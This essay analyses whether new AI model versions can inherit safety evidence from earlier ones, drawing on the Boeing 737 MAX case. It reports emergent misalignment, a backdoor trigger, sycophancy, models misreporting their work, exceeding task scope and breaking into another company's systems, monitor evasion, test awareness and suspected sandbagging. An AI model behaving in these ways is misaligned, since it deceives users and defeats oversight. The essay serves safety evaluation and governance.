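In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

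In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The code alone therefore cannot explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user.

The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Its answers to other questions were misaligned when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise. A developer who did not know the phrase could have tested this model extensively and found nothing wrong.

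Later work found the same effect in more models and with less training. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate of misaligned answers was as high as 50 percent in some cases. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in models with only half a billion weights. Training an extremely small adapter was enough to cause it. The amount of change to a model's weights is therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change.

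There are good reasons not to apply these rates to ordinary updates. The training data was deliberately bad, the first study chose questions that brought out the effect, and misaligned answers were much rarer on a wider set of questions. The damage may also be easy to repair if the developer notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored a model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign examples.

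Some faults also survive later updates. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on an AI system that revises its own instructions. After researchers gave it a contaminated set of test tasks, the system added a permanent instruction to skip a check that protects internet connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Testing only the latest change may therefore not be enough, although the fault in this case was in written instructions rather than the model's weights.

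### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

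OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally gave good results.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.
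- Some of the experts who tried the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
- A small number of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The company gave the good scores more weight than the experts' unease and went ahead with the release.

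The cause was probably a combination of changes OpenAI had made to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have ruled out this combined effect, and investigators found the same weakness in the review of MCAS.

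The user trial was also flawed because it measured whether users liked the model. People tend to like being agreed with, so a flattering model will do well in such a trial. Training on thumbs-up ratings had pushed the model toward flattery for the same reason. The trial therefore confirmed that the training had worked as intended, but it was a poor check on whether user approval was the right goal.

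OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also changed its procedures so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

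OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is strong evidence against relying on a developer's impression of how large an update is. It is weaker evidence about the most severe risks, because nobody found that the new version was better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

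### Two releases treated as minor

Less than two weeks before the sycophantic update, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025) that the model did not need a separate card because it was "not a frontier model". Yet the company claimed that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

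These two statements are compatible, because a model can be better than its predecessor at programming and still be less capable than the company's best model. Such a model is unlikely to create a severe danger that the best model did not already pose. But this argument covers only abilities. Without a system card, the public had less information about how GPT-4.1 behaved, though the missing card does not mean that OpenAI skipped its tests.

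Anthropic handled a similar case differently in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 as an improvement on Claude Opus 4. It explained in an addendum to the Opus 4 system card that its policy at the time required no further testing for severe risks, because the new model had reached neither the policy's fourfold trigger nor its six-month limit on fine-tuning.

Anthropic ran some automated tests for those risks anyway, and kept Opus 4.1 under the same protections as Opus 4. It also repeated its ordinary safety tests. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to about 98.8 percent of requests that violated Anthropic's rules, up from 97.3 percent for Opus 4, so the rate of harmful responses fell by more than half.

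In this case the update seems to have been as mild as Anthropic expected. Anthropic could check this because the tests were easy enough to repeat. It could carry over the parts of the Opus 4 assessment that took more work and still publish new evidence about the model it was releasing.

### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2

The first models in OpenAI's GPT-6 series show that a version number is a poor guide to safety. GPT-6 Astra, a major new version released in September 2026, behaved much better in some respects than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly harder to jailbreak, including in long interactions.

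OpenAI had also built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its instructions allowed. It based the test on the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). This is a large improvement, but it does not prove that the behaviour has gone. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, for instance, a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

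OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without asking for further instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe.

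The same model had improved on "model laziness", giving up less often when a task became hard. According to *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* in Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. That difficulty suggests a possible cause, because training a model to be persistent could also teach it to get around a restriction. OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model, and said that it would investigate.

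The episode is evidence that point releases need proper testing. GPT-6.1 Astra was nominally a smaller step than GPT-6 Astra, but it was worse at the kind of restraint that OpenAI had just advertised as an improvement. A developer that relied on the earlier result instead of retesting would have missed this. OpenAI's testing successfully found the problem before the public had the model. The accounts come from the press and no scores have been published, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regression was.

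OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, together with a model called GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). These show what the company tested again and how the results compared with those for GPT-6 Astra:

| Subject | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
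| Reporting on its own work | More likely to omit obstacles that it knew about |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading the monitor in some tests |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| AI self-improvement | The first model that OpenAI has released to reach its "High" threshold |

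The last row shows that minor versions can also reach new levels of capability. A developer that treated GPT-6.2 as a minor update and carried over the old capability results would have missed that it had crossed a threshold.

Awareness of being tested makes the other results harder to interpret. If the newer model recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, it may get the same score as the older model while behaving worse in ordinary use. Thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately did badly on some tests of biological knowledge, where OpenAI found little progress. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology, while another, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions. Either deliberate underperformance or differences between the tests could explain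 these mixed results.

OpenAI does not treat all its updates alike. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) called the approach to safeguards for GPT-5.2, a point release, "largely the same" and referred readers to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, has new sections for GPT-6.1 Terra on jailbreaks, hallucinations, mental health and alignment, among other subjects.

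A model can also change without getting a new number. In August 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its programming tool Codex stayed on the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two by month. Anyone who cites a test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" without the month could be citing evidence about a different model from the one they mean.

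### The same tests on successive versions

Researchers have to run the same tests on older and newer versions of many models to find out what usually happens, because individual releases can only show what is possible.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, has the most encouraging results. It compared three pairs of models on combinations of a task and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. It ran each combination four times and recorded whether the agent's work was compromised in any of them. The percentages in the two middle columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

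| Older and newer version | Older version compromised at least once | Newer version compromised at least once | Average share of runs compromised, where both versions were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | 698 of 812 (86%) | 393 of 812 (48%) | Fell from 96.1% to 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 403 of 719 (56%) | 183 of 719 (25%) | Fell from 95.0% to 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 465 of 812 (57%) | At least 465 of 812 (57%) | Fell from 93.6% to 89.0% |

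The improvements in Qwen and Claude are large for such minor steps in the version number. Opus 4.8 avoided compromise in 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 had failed, and failed in only seven where Opus 4.6 had not. For Qwen the numbers were 310 and five. Each combination was run only four times, so some of the new failures may be due to chance.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports more mixed results. It compares how often older and newer models from nine product families break rules to achieve a goal, using the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were for xAI's Grok, at 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, at 14.9.

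The researchers base their claim about regressions on only these two increases, because in both cases the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. If nothing had changed in any family, chance alone would produce about 0.2 such increases among nine comparisons. Two are therefore hard to dismiss as chance, especially because they are so large. The smaller differences, in either direction, could easily be noise in a test with 40 scenarios.

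*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found changes in both directions across eight releases from four families. The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded, using prompts with text alone and prompts that also included images:

| Family | Change in attack success | Position among the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Up 8% overall: up 18% with images, down 4% with text alone | Between the extremes |
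| Claude | Up 10% | Still the least harmful |
| Pixtral | Down 7% | Still the most harmful |
| Qwen | Down 5% | Between the extremes |

A developer that tested the newer GPT model only with text would have concluded that it had become safer. Claude was still safer than Pixtral even though Claude had got worse and Pixtral had improved, so a trend is also not enough to choose a model by.

Safety can also worsen in one model generation and improve in the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) examines four generations of Google's Gemma models, using a program that repeatedly alters its attacks and keeps a varied collection of the most successful. These attacks drew harmful content from Gemma 2 in 19.0 percent of cases, Gemma 3 in 33.7 percent and Gemma 4 in 12.3 percent. Gemma 3 was the worst of these three in every run, but each model had only three runs, so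 the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

Even against Gemma 4, the safest generation, 52.8 percent of attacks involving misinformation succeeded, whereas requests for help with cybercrime almost never did. An overall score would not show that the model had a serious weakness on misinformation.

In the Gemma study, attacks that worked on one generation succeeded against another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time. Gemma 3 was much more vulnerable to attacks developed specifically for it, so a developer that only replayed old attacks might greatly overestimate its robustness. Repeating old tests is useful for checking whether a known problem has returned, but developers also need to look for new attacks.

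Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can also be misleading. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* measures the gap between how well models write working code and how well they write secure code. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in the intermediate version, then narrowed in the newest to less than it was in the first.

That widening appeared when the researchers gave each model 50 attempts at a problem, but not when they gave it only one. A single attempt measures whether a typical answer is secure, while 50 attempts measure whether the model can produce a secure answer at all. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same update, and a developer could accurately report either one.

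Improvements are at least as common as regressions in these studies, and in *V³AST-Bench* they are much larger, so the studies don't show that newer versions are generally less safe. But whether a new version improves or regresses varies by model family and by test, so it is unsafe to assume that a successor has kept its predecessor's good results.

The comparisons are less informative about the size of an update. Many span whole generations of models, and even when the version number changes only slightly, outsiders rarely know how much training separates the two models, so they cannot plot changes in training against changes in behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments measure both, but under conditions that developers try to avoid.

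### Which updates attract attention

Updates that go wrong are more likely to become known than updates that go well. OpenAI publicly explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update twice, but it had released other major updates to the same model that it did not have to withdraw. Counting well-known failures would therefore exaggerate how often updates cause trouble.

A bias also runs in the other direction, because some failures are hard to notice. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and many of them could see that it had begun to flatter them. Very few users ask for help with a pathogen, and those who receive it have no reason to complain. An update that weakened the safeguards against giving such help could go unnoticed for a long time. Problems that developers find before release can also stay private unless the company reports them or, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, a newspaper does.

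Studies that test successive versions avoid much of this problem because researchers can choose the models without knowing which updates went badly. But researchers mostly choose well-known releases, and surprising regressions may be easier to publish than comparisons that find little change. To estimate how often updates actually go badly, researchers would need a developer's results for every update, including those it abandoned and those nobody noticed.

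Even if updates rarely made models less safe, the risk would matter for companies that update their models often. If one update in 20 made a model materially less safe, a developer releasing monthly updates would have a 46 percent chance of releasing at least one such update within a year.

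## How far the aviation case applies to AI

The 737 MAX crashes had nothing to do with AI. MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing from experience. But Boeing and the FAA had to decide how much earlier evidence still applied to a changed product, and AI developers face the same decision with every release. An argument from one to the other has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lighter review of a changed product relies on evidence carried over from an earlier one.
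2. Carried-over evidence holds only while the assumptions behind it hold.
3. On the MAX, an assumption failed unnoticed because the review followed the changes that Boeing had declared.
4. AI developers update their models under similar conditions.
5. So nobody should presume that a new version has inherited its predecessor's safety.

Before relying on an old test result for a new model version, a developer has to show that the result still applies. The developer may not need to repeat every test, and the new version may well be safer than the old one.

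### Who has drawn the comparison

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind three disasters: the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the MAX crashes. The term "normalisation of deviance" comes from a study of *Challenger*. It describes what happens when an organisation repeatedly departs from a safety norm without harm, until its staff regard the departure as normal. The researchers attribute this to commercial pressure, false assurance from past success, internal divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and weakening outside oversight. They see all four in AI development, and recommend that each more capable generation of systems have "its own affirmative safety evidence", regardless of how earlier generations performed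 in use.

They use the MAX mainly to illustrate weak oversight. They also confuse the aircraft's type certificate with the pilots' type rating when they suggest that certifying the MAX as a variant let Boeing avoid simulator training.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose well-documented disasters, so their cases show how this drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also acknowledge that revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers could mean that AI companies are learning. They suggest checking whether changes follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to drift. Zhu found that most changes to existing safety commitments weakened, removed or moved them. This looks more like drift, but applying the test requires knowing when the changes were made.

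*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAX to argue against letting companies certify their own products. It calls for independent auditors with access to AI companies' confidential information. A separate part of the paper, which does not discuss the MAX, proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how the company makes it available. A material change would downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger a downgrade.

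*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) starts from aviation's software standards and never mentions the MAX. One of those standards, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to build and check aircraft software. If neither the tool nor its operating environment has changed, the old approval stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the applicant analyses the effects and renews any part of the approval that those effects undermine. Even a tiny change counts if it alters how the tool's output supports certification.

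Zietsman wants similar rules for the documents that instruct AI systems, such as the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. In a sample of 34 such documents, none stated when it would need review.

The table shows how much of the argument each work supports.

| Step | Barkett and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Zietsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter review relies on old evidence | Partly: they warn against treating earlier releases as proof | Not discussed | Yes, for software tools |
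| Old evidence expires with its assumptions | Not in these terms | Yes, for audits | Yes, for tools and documents |
| The MAX is an example of this | No | No | No |
| AI developers work under similar conditions | Yes | Yes, where they assess themselves | No: aviation's software rules break down for AI systems |
| A new version needs its own evidence | Yes, for each more capable generation | Yes, after a material change | Only for documents |

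None of the three uses the MAX to show that evidence carried over from an earlier version can stop being valid without anyone noticing. That claim is an inference from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings on the angle-of-attack sensor.

Other writers have drawn different lessons from the MAX. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, treats it as a case of automation that people could not easily override. Quartz's *What the 737 Max crisis can teach the autonomous vehicles industry* warns against letting makers of self-driving cars certify their own technology, and the Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* is about what companies gain by neglecting safety. These may be good lessons, but they would apply just as well to a wholly new product as to a modified one.

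### Whether old evidence expires

A developer that skips a test usually relies on an earlier result instead. Sometimes that result comes from a different model, as in OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Developers are most likely to reuse results from slow and expensive tests, such as trials of how much a model helps novices.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why such evidence can fail even when every study behind it is sound. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are two inferences, and *W* means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, then:

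*W*(*C*₁) and *W*(*C*₂) do not together imply *W*(*C*₂ after *C*₁).

A developer may have good evidence that its old model refuses dangerous requests and that its new model answers everyday questions much as the old one did. This does not show that the new model also refuses dangerous requests, because the two models were compared only on everyday questions. The fine-tuning experiments on harmless data show how wrong it can be to assume otherwise.

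Reynolds requires two inferences to match in what the researchers studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period before they can be combined. If they don't match, someone has to supply evidence that connects them. Legal research companies once advertised that the design of their AI tools prevented hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

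ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions, is a similar example from aviation. Engineers can check that its neural network matches a table of approved manoeuvres for every possible input. Zietsman points out that this guarantee depends on the table's assumptions, including that the sensors are perfect. If a sensor is faulty, the network may match the table exactly and still output the wrong manoeuvre.

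A failed assumption limits what an old result can show without making the result false, as with the service record of the MAX's angle-of-attack sensor.

### What the MAX adds

Boeing left the sensor out of its review because the sensor had not changed, and so missed the new danger of a false reading. But outdated guidance on pilots and poor disclosure to the FAA also contributed, and both could have affected an entirely new aircraft too. The MAX is therefore better evidence for checking inherited assumptions than for requiring a new certificate.

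The MAX is also a single case. The FAA had approved eleven earlier derivatives of the 737, and an estimate of how often carried-over evidence fails would have to include any failures in those aircraft that never caused an accident. For AI, the studies of successive model versions are much better evidence of how often safety results change. The MAX is more useful for directing developers' attention to unchanged parts that now have a different function.

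AI products also have unchanged parts that depend on parts that change. For example, a developer may use a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the developer tests the monitor on one model and keeps it for the next, the old score still holds only if the new model's reasoning reveals its intentions just as clearly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitor in some tests. A review limited to what had changed could leave out the monitor, just as Boeing left out the sensor.

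The tests themselves are another example, since they may stop working on a model that recognises them more often.

### Whether minor updates should get less scrutiny

Like Boeing, AI developers describe their own changes, have commercial reasons to call a change small, and employ most of the people who understand the product. These similarities alone do not mean every update needs a thorough review, and aviation does not treat every change alike.

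Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from aviation in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, which is about companies that modify other companies' models. They note that aviation regulators separate minor changes from major ones, and suggest that minor model updates might need little or no oversight while major ones would trigger a full re-evaluation.

Testing minor updates less than major ones is sensible if someone can tell which updates are minor. In aviation, a minor change is one with no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability. Engineers can often tell from the design whether a change is minor, before anyone builds the part. For an AI model, the developer usually has to train the new version and test it to find out what changed. Tiers could still work for AI, but the developer would have to run some broad tests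 on each update before assigning it to a tier, instead of using the update's size or version number to decide whether to run those tests.

Williams and colleagues draw a second lesson from aviation that fits the MAX better. When another company modifies a certified aircraft, the regulator considers both the new part and its effect on the original design. They would similarly have AI developers evaluate the whole modified model.

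### What AI developers can do that Boeing could not

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that AI developers can repeat many of their tests with little effort. An automated test that worked on the last model will usually run on the next one, and mostly needs computing time. Safety analysis for an aircraft takes far more labour. Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) describes engineers completing tens of thousands of hours of analysis on the systems of the 737-10, the largest MAX.

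Developers can also release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for about 20 months.

Staged release works best for faults that are common and easy to see. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a trial of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of including a case. Withdrawing a model also cannot undo harm already done, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

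Some harm also happens before release. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so a staged public release could not have prevented the break-in.

Barkett and colleagues add that a staged release can repeat NASA's mistake with *Challenger* if the people urging caution have to prove a model unsafe to keep it from moving to the next stage. They want developers to require positive evidence of safety at each stage, and to give the power to stop a release to someone other than the people responsible for shipping the model.

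### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation has a detailed safety code that manufacturers did not write for themselves. The code includes a rule on crew alerts, so Boeing and the FAA could argue over whether the MAX met that rule. AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds and tests, so there may be no independent standard against which to judge a new version.

Aviation also has a regulator that can refuse approval. The nearest equivalent for AI is in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, those whose intended use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the AI Act treats such a system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of extending a medical system to a new clinical use. These rules concern a system and its purpose,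 so they do not require a new approval each time a developer updates a general-purpose model.

A more fundamental difference is that engineers cannot trace a model's behavior to its parts as they can an aircraft's. An aircraft engineer can follow the connection from a sensor to a computer to a motor. DO-178C, the standard for the most critical aircraft software, also requires engineers to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. Nobody can trace a model's refusal of a dangerous request to specific weights with the same confidence. Zietsman concludes that aviation's software rules cannot be applied to AI systems, only to the documents that govern them.

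That conclusion seems right for the rules on tracing code, but less so for the rule that an applicant must justify reusing an old approval. A developer can compare two models' behaviour without knowing which weights produced it. Because a model has no parts list, the developer cannot use its design to rule out an effect, which makes such comparisons more important.

The FAA committee's 2026 proposal would treat any part of uncertain status as affected. Applied to a fine-tuned AI model, the same principle would make almost all of its behaviour an affected area. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) takes a similar position, pairing techniques that alter the whole model with full re-validation. After such a change, a developer cannot undo one component alone and has to restore an entire earlier version, losing any improvements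 made since.

Finally, AI developers release products much faster than aircraft manufacturers. The FAA approved the 737-8 more than five years after Boeing applied, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Reviewing each update for three months would have taken 15 months, so OpenAI would have had to run several reviews at once or release fewer updates. Airlines also take years to receive a large fleet, whereas a new fault in a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

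Copying the FAA's whole approval process would be slow, and the safety code it depends on does not exist for AI. But there is reason to retest more of each new AI model and carry over less evidence from earlier versions, because tests are cheap and developers have a harder time justifying the use of old evidence without a parts list.

### Whether heavy review would delay safety fixes

A strict rule could keep a dangerous model in use while its developer tests the fix. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI systems in government agencies, makes the related objection that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment.

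The strength of this objection depends on how often fixes cause new problems. Suppose a flaw produces 100 harmful answers a day and testing a fix takes ten days, so waiting allows 1,000 more harmful answers. Suppose also that 5 percent of such fixes introduce a fault that produces 500 harmful answers a day and goes unnoticed for 60 days. Each untested fix would then cause 1,500 harmful answers on average, so testing is worth the wait if it catches all these faults. If only 2 percent of fixes introduce such a fault, the average falls to 600 and the developer should release the fix at once.

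The MAX is an example of how much harm a delay can do. The second crash happened while Boeing was still working on new software, and releasing it sooner might have saved 157 lives. But grounding the aircraft would also have prevented the crash, and Boeing would not have had to rush the software.

That choice is much easier for AI developers. If an update is dangerous, they can often restore the previous model while they test a repair. If the previous model has the same flaw, they could instead release a narrow fix after a short set of tests and complete the remaining tests by a fixed deadline. If they missed the deadline, they would have to withdraw the feature or limit access.

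US medical device regulation allows some of this to be settled in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The plan lists future modifications, such as retraining, and the tests each one must pass. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission. If a change fails a test, the agency's guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not make the change. An AI developer could prepare a similar plan for likely repairs, but it would not cover unanticipated problems.

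### A change rule for models

A workable rule for AI updates would borrow aviation's discipline about old evidence without copying its whole system of certificates. It would have five parts:

1. The developer compares each new version with a fixed reference model, the last one to receive a full assessment.
2. It lists every earlier result that it wants to reuse, with the assumptions that have to hold.
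3. It tests the whole product as customers will use it, including tools, filters and monitors.
4. It publishes which evidence is new and which is old, with the version and date of each test.
5. Someone independent of the release decides whether the evidence is good enough.

The fixed reference keeps small changes from accumulating unnoticed across releases. The list of assumptions forces the developer to consider parts it has not changed. Reynolds's five points of comparison would be a good template for the list, since they require the developer to say exactly what it tested and when.

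The rule has no exemption for small amounts of training. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes that less critical aircraft systems be recertified when the distribution of the data or the model's architecture changes by more than 30 percent. Such a number is easy to apply, but a threshold on the amount of data could have missed the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned, because they were surely a tiny fraction of the data OpenAI had used to train it.

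The independent decision is the hardest part to arrange. A safety team inside the company could make the decision if the managers responsible for the release could not overrule it. An outside auditor would be more independent, but Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They recommend finding other ways to pay for audits.

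### An invented point release

Suppose a developer released a model called Tern 5.0 in January after a full assessment, and Tern 5.1 in April after a lighter one. It plans to release Tern 5.2 in July, using the same base model but with training to keep working for longer on programming tasks. It has kept the same monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and stops it from going beyond its instructions. The developer calls 5.2 a minor update.

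Under the proposed rule, the reference model is 5.0. The developer's list might look like this, with invented results:

| Evidence from Tern 5.0 | Assumption | What the developer finds for 5.2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-month trial found that the model gave novices little help with dangerous biology | The new model knows no more biology and is no easier to jailbreak | Both hold in new automated tests | Reuse the trial and disclose this |
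| Jailbreaks succeeded in 2 percent of attempts | Training has not weakened refusals | The success rate is still 2 percent | Publish the new result |
| The model tried to exceed its instructions in 1 task out of 1,000 | Customers' tasks are about as long as the test tasks | Customers will use 5.2 for much longer tasks, and the rate on these is 3 in 1,000 | Replace the old result |
| The monitor stopped 95 percent of those attempts | The model's reasoning reveals its attempts as clearly as before | The monitor now stops only 70 percent | Replace the old result |

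With Tern 5.0, the monitor missed 5 percent of the model's attempts to exceed its instructions, so one attempt succeeded in every 20,000 tasks. With 5.2, the model makes three times as many attempts and the monitor misses 30 percent of them, so about one succeeds in every 1,100 tasks, a rate 18 times higher. A developer that tested only the model, because nobody had changed the monitor, would have seen the attempts triple but missed most of the increase in failures.

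The choice of reference matters too. Suppose the rate for Tern 5.1 was already one in 3,300 and the lighter assessment in April did not measure it. The new model would then be only three times worse than 5.1.

The independent reviewer refuses to approve the release, and the developer retrains the monitor on examples from 5.2. The monitor now stops 96 percent of attempts, slightly more than it did with 5.0. But 5.2 still makes more attempts than 5.0 did, so about one task in 8,300 goes wrong, 2.4 times the original rate. The reviewer has to decide whether longer and more useful work justifies the extra risk. One option is to approve 5.2 only for tasks of the old length until the developer reduces the number of attempts.

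### What the rule would cost and miss

The tests on long tasks would be the main new expense. In 1,000 tasks, the developer would expect about three attempts from Tern 5.2, but it would have a 20 percent chance of seeing one or none and concluding that nothing had changed. The difference would be much clearer with 10,000 tasks, where it would expect about 30 attempts, compared with ten for 5.0. If each long task cost $5 to run, that test would cost $50,000. Thirty attempts are still too few to measure the monitor accurately, so testers would have to provoke several hundred more.

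The developer would also have to pay the reviewer and might release 5.2 a few weeks late. In return, it would avoid repeating the three-month biology trial. A large company could afford this for a flagship model. For a small company with many specialised models, the same work could cost more than the company earned from a model. The amount of testing should therefore depend partly on how much harm the model could do.

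The rule would miss assumptions that nobody thought to list. Boeing could have filled in a similar form and still left out the sensor. Barkett and colleagues recommend "pre-mortem" exercises, in which staff try to construct a plausible chain of decisions leading to a failure. Such an exercise might have led someone at Boeing to ask what MCAS would do with a false reading, but it would be less likely to uncover a new kind of behaviour in an AI model.

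Testing the whole product would not reliably find behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, or bad behaviour that a model avoids when it recognises a test. The reviewer would also depend on the developer for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Brundage and colleagues describe several levels of audit, of which only the highest could rule out significant deception by the developer, and they do not think audits at that level are feasible yet.

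Any mistake in the assessment of Tern 5.0 would also affect every later version that relied on that assessment. The developer could limit this by doing a full assessment at a fixed interval, perhaps once a year, and using the model that passes as the next reference.
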